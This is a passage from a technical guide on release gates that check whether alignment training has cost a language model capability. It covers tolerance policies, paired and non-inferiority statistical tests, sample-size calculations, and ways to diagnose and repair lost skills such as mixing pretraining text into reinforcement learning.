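$$T_b>\varepsilon_b\qquad\text{or}\qquad S_b(\text{reference})<c_b\ \text{ and }\ \frac{T_b}{S_b(\text{reference})}>\rho_b$$

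Here $\varepsilon_b$ is the ordinary tolerance, $\rho_b$ is the largest acceptable loss as a share of the reference score, and $c_b$ is the score below which this second limit applies. For AIME 2025, the sample policy sets $\varepsilon_b$ at 1 point, $\rho_b$ at 2% and $c_b$ at 20%. If the reference model scores 10%, the largest acceptable loss is 0.2 points, so the invented AIME result fails.

That limit is stricter than it may appear. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Even if both models attempt every problem 16 times, one fewer success in 480 attempts lowers the score by 0.21 points and blocks the release. The limit also changes abruptly at the cutoff, so a reference model scoring 19% can lose 0.38 points, while one scoring 21% can lose a whole point. NVIDIA uses a cutoff of 15% in another sample policy, so a developer should treat these numbers as starting points.

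### From compressed models to aligned ones

NVIDIA's release example concerns compressed models. Developers often store a finished model's parameters with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, then check that the smaller version works about as well as the original. The same rule applies to an aligned candidate, because the gate requires only two sets of results, however the second model was made. NVIDIA also mentions a fine-tuned model that gets better at writing code and worse at following instructions.

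The policy may need to change for aligned models, though. Treating nearly any drop as damage is reasonable for compression, which isn't supposed to alter a model's behavior. But alignment training changes behavior on purpose, and a developer might knowingly give up a little of one skill for a large gain in another. The tiers may also be wrong for an assistant whose main job is to follow instructions. NVIDIA's sample policy for compressed models makes IFEval, the test of precise instructions, advisory, so an aligned model could lose 12 points on it and still get a "go".

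For changes during training, NVIDIA offers a simpler policy, which makes GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and HumanEval all critical with a tolerance of 2 points.

### Why a missing result must block the release

If the gate skipped benchmarks without results, a candidate could pass without being tested on them. Missing results may be more common among the candidates that the gate should stop, because a damaged model might keep generating text until the evaluation times out.

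*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that failures of the testing infrastructure block a release but not count as failures of the model, so the team knows to fix the test and run it again. The "inconclusive" verdict from NVIDIA's gate serves a similar purpose. It returns an error code, as a no-go does, so a script that stops on errors will not release the candidate in either case. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* likewise advises keeping the old model when the evidence is inadequate.

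The software can report a benchmark as missing only if the policy lists it. If the developer forgot to list a translation test and nobody ran it, translation would not appear in the report.

### Why an average is a bad criterion

It would be simpler to average all the benchmarks and set one tolerance. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a good example of what can go wrong. Its experiments included further training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human preferences for helpful answers. One version trained on all the preference data and another on a random selection:

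| Benchmark | Before | All the data | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 68.78 | 66.22 | 68.22 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.62 | 81.57 | 83.11 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 66.46 | 62.80 | 59.15 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 |
| Average | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 |

The random selection lowered the average score by only 2.1 points, but the HumanEval score fell by 7.3, a net loss of 12 Python problems. Scores on the other four benchmarks fell by an average of 0.8. A developer choosing between the two trained models by average score would pick the second, which is worse at programming.

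An average also lets a gain on one benchmark offset an unrelated loss on another. In an average of five benchmarks, the 19 points that the persona data added to Tülu 3's IFEval score would cancel out a 19-point loss in reading. Each benchmark also counts for less as the developer adds more of them.

Some averages penalize a single low score more heavily. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce problems such as deception and flattery. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed, then combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 33%, but the geometric mean is zero. This works when the aim is to improve on every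 benchmark, but it would not suit a capability gate, because a candidate that exactly matched the reference model would also score zero. The researchers checked capabilities separately, one benchmark at a time.

A benchmark score is an average. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* warns that a candidate can get better at some problems and worse at others without any change in its score, and that a loss on an important subset, such as mathematical word problems, may not show up in the overall score. If such a subset matters to users, the developer can list it separately in the policy.

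A release gate that rejected a model for getting worse on any single question would be too strict, because it would block almost every new model. In the self-training experiments in *The Frontier Must Grow*, the last round of training made each of four models worse on 14 to 30% of the questions that its predecessor had answered correctly, even though each got more right overall. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed also changed which questions a model got right, but had little effect on average accuracy.

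### A gate that requires improvement

NVIDIA's gate would approve a candidate identical to the reference model. That is reasonable if the developer already has a reason to release it, such as lower cost or better ratings from users. A system that repeatedly trains and replaces its own model has a greater need to check that each replacement is worthwhile. *The Frontier Must Grow* specifies a release gate with four checks for such a system.

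First, the candidate must be better than the current model at the new tasks. The gate applies a sign test only to groups of related tasks on which the two models differ. The candidate passes the test if equally good models would produce such a lopsided result by chance less than 5% of the time. If the models differ on 20 groups, the candidate passes by winning 15 (a probability of 2.1%) but not 14 (5.8%). It must also solve at least as many tasks in total as the current model.

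The second check uses held-out tests from every earlier release and allows accuracy on each to fall by at most 5 points. The third uses the frozen suite of general tasks, with its tolerance of 2 points. Finally, the gate starts the model on the software that will serve users, confirms that it is the right version, and compares its answers to a few test questions with those it gave during evaluation. The answers must agree at least 75% of the time. This can catch an installation fault that the benchmarks would miss. Any check that did not run counts as failed.

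These rules have their own weaknesses. The general suite produces one accuracy figure, which can hide a large drop in one skill. If a tenth of the suite tested translation, the model could lose 20 points there and still pass. When the suite had 40 questions, one net lost answer lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so a tolerance of 2 points allowed no loss. The 200-question version allows a net loss of four answers. The second check's held-out questions cover facts that the model was never taught, so when a release teaches facts, passing this check is not evidence that the model remembers them.

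There is little evidence of how well the full gate works, because the main experiments used a simpler one that accepted any candidate with a net gain on a development set. The simpler gate accepted every candidate in the last two series. In the earlier of the two, one accepted candidate answered only one more question correctly than its predecessor on a separate exam, and another answered ten fewer.

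### Tolerances are conventions

Published tolerances vary widely, even within one company's software. NVIDIA's tool for examining a single benchmark defaults to a threshold of 5 points, and the company suggests lowering it to 1 for compression or fine-tuning. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, advises developers to stop when the alignment tax exceeds a threshold, typically a 2 to 5% loss on MMLU. Tice and colleagues called an average loss of 2 to 4 points minimal, but a loss of that size on any one critical benchmark would fail NVIDIA's release policy.

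The number of benchmark questions can also set a gate's tolerance without anyone choosing it. Chen and colleagues rejected a training method if the 95% confidence interval for the new model's score on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval lay entirely below the original model's interval. They used only 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, so the intervals were wide, and a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every selected method passed. They acknowledge that their gate rules out a collapse and does not certify that capabilities are unchanged.

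The Llama model trained on a random selection of preference data shows how much the choice matters. Its result depends on whose rule the developer adopts:

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, sample release policy | Blocked | HumanEval fell by 7.3 points and GSM8K by 1.7 |
| NVIDIA, policy for training changes | Blocked | HumanEval fell by 7.3 points |
| Roitman, 2 to 5% on MMLU | Passes | MMLU fell by 0.8% of its original score |
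| Chen and colleagues | Passes | No drop on their three benchmarks is near 11 points, and HumanEval is not one of them |

(NVIDIA's policies use MMLU-Pro instead of MMLU, but that makes no difference to the verdicts, since HumanEval alone is enough to block the model. The release policy applies its default tolerance of 1.5 points to GSM8K, which it does not list.)

A strict tolerance can also block good updates. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested a gate for updates to the software around AI agents that process credit applications. In one difficult case, with a tolerance of 0.005 (half a percentage point), the gate rejected the correct update 24 times, and the system recovered from its fault in only 5 of 10 runs. With a tolerance of 0.010, it recovered in all 10. Neither setting let a harmful update through, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection the stricter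 tolerance adds.

A developer can make a tolerance more meaningful by working out how it would affect users. If a product answers a million reading questions a day and the benchmark resembles them, a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy means about 10,000 more wrong answers daily. That may be acceptable for suggesting films but not for summarizing medical records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a threshold changed after the results are in becomes "an explanation for a decision already made," so the team should write down its tolerance before testing the first candidate.

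### What laboratories disclose

The numeric rules above come from software documentation, a guide and research papers. Large AI companies disclose much less about the rules they apply to their own products.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the chat models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that the versions before the public launch met Meta's "launch thresholds" for engagement and for following a character's description, but its account of the launch gives no figures. Both thresholds measure product goals, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at mathematics or reading. Reward scores can also mislead, since user engagement fell with version 12 even though reward models preferred its answers more than 70% of the time.

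Google also mentions thresholds without giving their values. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a model card (the document a developer publishes to describe a model and its tests), reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the August 2026 card for the next version, gives safety results as changes from the 3.6 model and concludes that the two perform similarly. A regression gate makes the same kind of comparison, but the card applies it to safety and tone and states no limit on how far a score may fall. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, the company says it expects some variation in the automated safety results and has people review the flagged material.

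OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and health questions. OpenAI has also described the stages of its pre-launch review, but that description gives no numerical limits for lost capability. Its researchers sometimes publish the comparisons needed to apply such a limit. Jagadeesh and colleagues did, but none of their scores fell, so they never had to decide how large a loss would be too much.

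None of these disclosures states how much capability a model may lose in alignment training, as a number, though another model card may. The omission is weak evidence about internal practice, since Google and Meta evidently have thresholds whose values they keep private. But it means outsiders cannot tell whether a company noticed a loss and accepted it or never measured it. Comparing scores across successive model cards may not settle this either, because Google warns that it keeps improving its safety evaluations and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

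## How much evidence a gate needs

A benchmark score is an estimate of skill. Another 200 equally suitable reading questions would give slightly different scores, and a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question differently on a second run. The measured drop in score can therefore be larger or smaller than the real loss of skill. Before relying on a one-point tolerance, a developer needs to know how large that difference is likely to be.

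### Three rules that look alike

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, by Zhang, Wu and Qian, compares three release rules. Let $D$ be the candidate's true change in score from the reference model (negative for a loss), and let $\hat D$ be the change the developer measures. The standard error, SE, describes how far $\hat D$ typically falls from $D$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

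| Rule | Release if | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | $\hat D\ge-\varepsilon$ | The measured drop is within the tolerance |
| No detected harm | $\hat D+z\,\mathrm{SE}\ge-\varepsilon$ | There is no strong evidence that the loss exceeds the tolerance |
| Non-inferiority | $\hat D-z\,\mathrm{SE}\ge-\varepsilon$ | There is strong evidence that the loss is smaller than the tolerance |

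For 95% confidence in one direction, $z$ is 1.645.

The no-detected-harm and non-inferiority rules differ by a single sign, so uncertainty has opposite effects on them. A small or noisy test has a large standard error, which raises the score a candidate needs under the non-inferiority rule but lowers it under the no-detected-harm rule, since harm is harder to detect when the results are noisy.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with a true loss of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10. A developer would release this model 56% of the time under the no-detected-harm rule and 0.08% of the time under the non-inferiority rule. The same calculation gives 7% for the point-estimate rule. With only a quarter of the questions, the standard error would double and the no-detected-harm figure would rise to about 81%, so a developer using that rule could get more candidates through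 by testing them less.

### Testing many groups at once

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate that has to pass on several groups of test items, such as different languages or subjects, with 512 items in each. In one group, the candidate's true loss was 2.2 points, just over the tolerance of 2. In all the others, it had improved by 8 points. Every release was therefore a mistake. Each rule made that mistake in the following share of 20,000 trials:

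| Rule | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The point-estimate rule does little better than a coin toss because the true loss is so close to the tolerance. The no-detected-harm rule gets worse as the number of groups grows because the standard correction for running many tests requires stronger evidence of harm from each one. The correction guards against the few false alarms expected from 32 tests, but it also makes real harm easier to miss.

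A loss of 2.2 points is hardly worse than one of 2 points, so releasing this candidate would not be a disaster. But a normal approximation suggests that, with 32 groups, the no-detected-harm rule would also have about a 50% chance of releasing a candidate that had lost 4.6 points in one group.

The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of groups. The gate releases a harmful candidate only if the candidate passes in every group, including the one where it is harmful, and a valid test passes it there at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass in the other groups can only reduce that chance.

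The cost is that good candidates fail more often, since each group gives them another chance to be unlucky. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that had improved by one point in every group. The non-inferiority rule released it at these rates:

| Items per group | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| 2,048 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

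These figures assume that luck in one group is unrelated to luck in another. When the groups' results rose and fell together, the candidate passed all 32 groups of 512 items 95.7% of the time. Correcting for 32 groups anyway would have made things much worse, lowering the 23.9% in the table to roughly zero.

The study's evidence comes mostly from simulations. Its only real models were small networks that classify handwritten digits. The gate certified no upgrades in ten runs with them, even though extra training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9% in five of those runs. There was too little test data. With about 36 images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points, the statistical bound had a margin of about 41 points, so even a perfect candidate would have failed.

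Zhang and colleagues calculate that just reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit. Their bound doesn't use how often two models agree, so a test that did would need far fewer images. Still, they have not shown that a developer could certify a language model upgrade at a realistic cost.

### Comparing the models question by question

The candidate and the reference model answer the same questions, so a developer can compare them on each one. Suppose they give these results on 200 questions (the numbers are invented):

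| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | 128 | 18 |
| **Reference wrong** | 12 | 42 |

The reference model scores 73% and the candidate 70%. McNemar's test uses only the 30 of 200 questions that exactly one model got right, and the reference model got 18 of those. If the models are equally good, each of the 30 is equally likely to favor either one. The chance that at least 18 would go against the candidate is then 18%, so the 3-point drop could easily be luck. The candidate would have to lose 20 of the 30, a net loss of 10 questions, to bring the chance just below 5%.

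On 12,000 questions with the same percentages, 1,080 disagreements would go against the candidate and 720 in its favor. Luck could not plausibly explain that gap. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this one-sided version of the test for detecting damage to language models. A developer who used it as a gate and released every candidate without a significant drop would be applying a no-detected-harm rule with a tolerance of zero.

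For a non-inferiority test, the developer needs the standard error of the difference. If the models differ in correctness on a share $p$ of $N$ questions, and the true change is small, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}}$$

With $p=0.15$, the standard error on 200 questions is 2.7 points. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% margin of about 4.5 points. The margin is 2.8 points on 500 questions and 0.6 on 12,000.

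Treating the two scores as unrelated would lose much of this precision. For two models that each score about 70% on 200 questions, the margin would be 7.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it requires no extra questions. The developer only has to keep each model's result for each question.

How often two models disagree depends on what changed between them. Kübler and colleagues found that two compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model differed from the original on 15.5% and 20.5% of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. Even changes that should have no effect, such as running the same model on different hardware, altered 1.3 to 2.8% of the results across six benchmarks.

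Alignment training probably changes more answers than compression does. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, for example, the self-trained models got worse on 14 to 30% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, and improved on others. If the disagreement rate is 30%, the margins above grow to 6.4 points on 200 questions and 0.8 points on 12,000.

### How many questions a tolerance requires

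The developer also wants good candidates to pass reasonably often. The chance that they do is called the power of the test. For 80% power, the number of questions is approximately

$$N=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p}}{\varepsilon+D}\right)^2$$

The 0.842 comes from the 80%. The denominator is the distance between the candidate's true change and the largest acceptable loss. With a one-point tolerance and 15% disagreement, the requirements are:

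| Candidate's true change | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point better | 2,300 |
| No change | 9,300 |
| 0.5 points worse | 37,100 |
| 0.9 points worse | 927,000 |

A candidate whose true loss is close to the tolerance is therefore almost impossible to certify. A developer willing to release a model that has lost one point needs a tolerance larger than one point. Raising the tolerance from one point to two would cut the number of questions needed to certify an unchanged model from 9,300 to 2,300.

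Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how often a compressed model disagreed with its original in 1,707 published comparisons. The typical rate was 14.0% on MMLU, 7.7% on GSM8K and 4.8% on GPQA. For a margin of 2 points, the same formula gives 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, even though GPQA is harder. The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree, which a developer can't guess from a benchmark's difficulty.

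Most published comparisons are too small to show either that two models perform about the same or that they differ. Singh tested each comparison for whether it showed that the models were within 2 points of each other, and for whether it showed a significant difference. Among community-made models from 2023, 69% of comparisons showed neither, as did 78% in a newer set from a single vendor. Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found that none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

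### What a one-point limit on a small benchmark can show

The three rules behave very differently on small and large benchmarks. These are approximate chances of release with a one-point tolerance and 15% disagreement:

| Rule | 200 questions, no change | 200 questions, 3 points lost | 12,000 questions, no change | 12,000 questions, 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 64% | 23% | over 99% | under 1% |
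| No detected harm | 98% | 82% | over 99% | under 1% |
| Non-inferiority | 10% | 1% | 88% | under 1% |

A benchmark of 200 questions is too small, whichever rule the gate uses. The point-estimate rule blocks more than a third of unchanged candidates and releases nearly a quarter of those that have lost three times the tolerance. The non-inferiority rule rarely releases candidates with that loss, but it requires a measured gain of about 3.5 points, so it blocks nine out of ten unchanged ones.

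A one-point limit on a small benchmark can catch a large loss, but it can't show that the true loss is below one point. If the measured drop on 200 questions is one point, a true loss of five points is still consistent with the data.

NVIDIA's release gate applies the point-estimate rule, since it calculates a confidence interval but doesn't use it in the decision. The gate reports insufficient evidence only when there are fewer than ten shared questions or when records are missing, so a benchmark of 30 problems gets a firm pass or breach. The guide, however, suggests that a drop gets the insufficient-evidence status if it exceeds the tolerance on a small sample without being statistically significant.

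NVIDIA's tool for examining a single benchmark is closer to a no-detected-harm rule, since it defines a pass as no evidence of a meaningful regression. It avoids the worst problem with that rule by returning "inconclusive" when there are too few questions to detect a drop of the chosen size. The documentation gives HumanEval as an example. If two models agree on 90% of its 164 problems, they differ on only about 16. McNemar's test would find a significant drop only if the candidate failed at least 12 of those, a net loss of 8 problems or 4.9 percentage points.

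NVIDIA's suggested settings for automatic checks during development are more realistic for small samples. They allow a drop of 5 points on 100 problems, or 10 points in a quick check on 50.

A developer could use a non-inferiority gate, which requires the whole confidence interval for the change in score to lie above the negative tolerance. This can change the decision on a large benchmark. One of Kübler and colleagues' compressed 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.79 points below the original over about 25,000 questions, with a standard error of 0.19. With a one-point tolerance, it would pass a gate that checks only the point estimate but fail the non-inferiority gate, because the loss could be as large as 1.1 points.

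A compressed 70-billion-parameter model shows the reverse. It scored 0.29 points lower over about 20,000 questions, a statistically significant drop, but the upper bound on its loss is only about 0.5 points, so it would pass a one-point non-inferiority test. McNemar's test can show that a loss is probably real, but the developer still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

Requiring non-inferiority on every benchmark would block many good releases, particularly when a benchmark consists of a few hundred expensive coding tasks. A reasonable compromise is to require it on the large benchmarks and use the small ones, with wider tolerances, to flag possible regressions. The release report should then state that passing a small benchmark does not show that the model has kept the skill.

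### Choosing among candidates and reusing the test

The calculations so far are for a single test of one candidate. But a training run produces many checkpoints, and a developer may be tempted to test them all and release whichever one passes.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that had each lost 2.05 points, just over the tolerance of 2, and gave each a valid non-inferiority test on 2,048 items. Each candidate had only about a 4% chance of passing by luck, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the allowed 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced that figure to 3.0%.

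In the simulation, each candidate's results were independent. Real checkpoints from one training run resemble one another and answer the same questions, so chance errors in their scores would tend to go in the same direction, and the uncorrected figure would probably be lower. The correction works in either case, but it requires many more questions. With 100 candidates, $z$ rises from 1.645 to 3.29, which doubles every margin. In the earlier example, the requirement for an unchanged model rises from 9,300 questions to about 25,600.

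A developer can usually test more efficiently by splitting the questions into a development set and a test set. They can compare as many candidates as they like on the development set, then choose one and run it on the test set. That final test needs no correction, because the developer chose the candidate without seeing its test results. Zhang and colleagues also describe a way to test several candidates, in which the developer sets the order in advance and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5% significance level.

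Retraining a failed candidate and testing it again on the same questions is also a form of search, even if it takes months. Zhang and colleagues advise using new data for the next attempt, unless the developer planned for repeated tests from the start. Using new data is difficult with public benchmarks because developers reuse the same questions across releases.

Even with fresh data, the risk grows with each candidate tested. If a developer tested 12 candidates a year, all just beyond the tolerance, and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of releasing at least one would be 46%. Splitting the 5% among the year's candidates would prevent this, but would require wider margins.

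Sequential methods let a developer check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes one for language model updates, using confidence intervals that remain valid no matter how often they are checked. The method is meant to limit changes outside the area an update was supposed to affect. It measures how often the old and new models disagree outside that area, so it needs no answer key. The limits for successive updates combine into a single limit for the model's lifetime.

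### Asking each question more than once

When new questions are expensive, a developer can have each model answer the existing ones several times and average the results. This reduces the noise from random word choice but not the noise from having only a limited set of questions. Miller's formula for the standard error separates the two:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{questions}}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

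$V_{\text{questions}}$ measures how much the models' true difference varies from question to question, $V_{\text{answers}}$ measures the randomness of their answers, and $K$ is the number of answers per question.

In Miller's example, a benchmark has 198 questions, and the test looks for a difference in either direction with 80% power. The smallest difference it can detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, even unlimited answers per question would lower this minimum only to about 6.6 points.

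When two similar models are compared, randomness in their answers often adds more noise than the choice of questions. Wang (2025) found this in most of the paired comparisons he examined in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On HumanEval, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the developer treats the scores as unrelated and collects one answer per problem. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, as does averaging several answers per problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Release gates should benefit from this because the candidate and the reference model often share a base model.

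Sixteen attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems should not count as 480 independent tests, because if a problem is easy for a model, the model will tend to solve it on every attempt.

Questions that share a passage raise a similar issue, because their results are not independent. DROP, the reading benchmark on which InstructGPT's score fell, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error of one Anthropic model's DROP score. The effect on a difference between two models may be smaller, but the developer should calculate it before treating the questions as independent.

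Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce randomness, unless users will get the model at that temperature. Lowering it changes the behavior that the developer is trying to measure.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree. They ran the original 8-billion-parameter model ten times on MMLU-Pro and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half the benchmark but kept 86 to 89% of the original model's disagreements with the two compressed versions.

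The shortcut is riskier for an aligned candidate. Alignment can change how a model presents its answers, so the candidate may fail on questions that the original always got right. The developer would also have to adjust the tolerance, because the same number of lost answers is a larger percentage of a smaller benchmark.

### Equivalence tests and Bayesian gates

An equivalence test checks whether two models are within a certain margin of each other in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin, and both must pass. In practice, this means checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Yuan's 5-point standard for a preserved skill was a test of this kind.

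Equivalence is a sensible goal for a compressed model, which is meant to behave like the original, but it is usually the wrong goal for a release gate because it would block a candidate that improved too much. An equivalence test also needs more data. Singh's question counts assume 80% power, which is correct for a one-sided non-inferiority test of an unchanged model. With the same number of questions, an equivalence test would have only about 60% power, because the model could fail by chance if it scored either too low or too high.

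Bayesian methods express the evidence as a probability that the candidate is worse. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for systems that look up documents before answering. It starts by treating every possible pass rate as equally likely, then updates this with the test results for each model. The risk of regression is

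$$\rho=P\big(p_{\text{candidate}}<p_{\text{reference}}-\delta\mid\text{data}\big)$$

where $p_{\text{candidate}}$ and $p_{\text{reference}}$ are the models' true pass rates and $\delta$ is the tolerance, 3 points by default. A risk of 80% or more blocks the release. In the stricter of two settings, a risk between 40% and 80% sends the candidate to a person for review.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated tests with 20 to 200 items. When the candidate was truly 5 points worse, the stricter gate released it in 22 to 35% of trials, depending on the number of items, compared with 29 to 42% for a point-estimate rule. The stricter gate also blocked or sent to review 24 to 49% of unchanged candidates. It treats the two models' results as independent, which was true in the simulation. When both models answer the same questions, treating their results as independent overstates the uncertainty, so the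 gate sends more candidates to review than a paired comparison would.

The improvement over the point-estimate rule is small because a 40% threshold is lenient. The gate would release a candidate with a 39% chance of being worse by more than the tolerance. A developer who wanted protection similar to a 95% non-inferiority test would have to lower the threshold to about 5%, and would then need a similar amount of data to that test.

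Bayesian intervals can be useful on small benchmarks, where the normal approximation becomes unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with 100 questions and found that the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained a model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals came much closer to 95%. With 20 questions, the normal approximation can give a model with a perfect score an interval of zero width, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%.

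## What developers do when a model fails the gate

A failed gate shows a developer which score dropped but not why. The model may have forgotten the skill. The skill may instead be suppressed, meaning that the model still has it but no longer uses it without a clearer prompt. Or the model may do the task correctly but write the answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. Heavy retraining makes sense only if the model has forgotten the skill.

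### Diagnosing the loss

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single point in training can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. To tell them apart, the developer has to change something and test again.

The simplest check is to read the failed answers and rescore them more leniently, as Yuan did with the section names in company filings. If the answers are still wrong, the developer can add worked examples to the prompt to show what the task requires and what an answer should look like. The model will improve if that information was all it lacked. The developer should also test the reference model with and without the examples, because they usually help it too. Running the base model on the failed tasks shows whether the skill was there before alignment.

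When Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on the reading test DROP, their supervised model scored 15.8 without worked examples, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. With examples, the two scored 35.9 and 35.3, so the supervised model could evidently still do the task. After reinforcement learning, fixing the loss on SQuADv2, another reading test, needed more than a better prompt, because the loss was 20.6 points without examples and still 17.8 with them.

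A model that fails even when given examples may still have the skill, so a developer can also retrain it briefly on the old task. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned one task and then another. Within 150 training steps on the second task, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then fine-tuned checkpoints for one pass on half of the first task's data and tested them on the other half. Accuracy recovered, even though the retraining data did not include the knowledge needed to answer the test questions. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes are often enough to reverse this kind of loss, while real forgetting requires extensive retraining.

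The retraining test works best for facts, because learning one fact does not teach the model another. It is less conclusive for a skill such as translation, since the new examples may teach some of the skill again.

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient scoring restores the score | Changed format | Correct the scorer, or train the model on the required format |
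| Worked examples restore it | Suppressed skill | Change the product's prompt, or add a few training examples |
| Brief retraining restores it | Suppressed skill, or one that is quick to relearn | Add a small sample of the task to training |
| Nothing restores it, but the reference model succeeds | Probably forgotten | Use one of the larger repairs below |
| The reference model fails too | The loss did not come from this training | Check the benchmark and earlier training stages |

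### Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

OpenAI's repair for InstructGPT was to keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues called the method PPO-ptx, after proximal policy optimization (PPO), their reinforcement learning algorithm. It adds a third term to the standard objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

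Here $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pre}}$, and the new term increases as the model predicts the passage better. The team set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. The terms are on different scales, so this does not mean that pretraining text mattered 28 times as much as the reward. For each small batch, the software computed one gradient from the reward and one from the pretraining text, then added them.

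The team used eight pretraining examples for every training episode, or about two million examples for 256,000 episodes. Reinforcement learning started from a supervised checkpoint whose training mix also contained 10% pretraining data.

These are the changes from GPT-3 for the largest model, in points:

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning alone, with worked examples | With pretraining text, with worked examples | Reinforcement learning alone, no examples | With pretraining text, no examples |
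|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −3.2 | +2.9 | −3.8 | +2.6 |
| SQuADv2 | −17.8 | +0.2 | −20.6 | −4.5 |
| DROP | −7.5 | −1.9 | −14.5 | −12.3 |
| French to English | −13.4 | −3.2 | −14.8 | −4.6 |

HellaSwag scores recovered completely, and translation scores recovered about three quarters of their loss. SQuADv2 scores lagged only when the prompt had no examples. DROP scores without examples hardly improved, probably because most of that loss had already occurred in supervised training, when the model stopped doing the task unless the prompt included examples.

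Adding the pretraining text had little effect on the contractors' preferences, though the larger models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The loss was larger on TruthfulQA, where the share of true and informative answers fell from 75.2% to 68.9%. When the prompt also told the model to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, the share fell from 58.8% to 31.5%. Automatic scoring overstated the original model's gains on this test, so the real drop may be smaller. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that the method can bring back bad behavior present in the pretraining data, and suggest filtering that data.

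Mixing in pretraining text also doubled the training time. With four times as many text examples as episodes, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32 times as many, human ratings improved in early experiments, but training took several times longer. Even so, training the largest InstructGPT model this way took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. A bigger obstacle for many developers is that they don't have the pretraining data, because they build on someone else's model.

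### A stronger penalty or an earlier checkpoint

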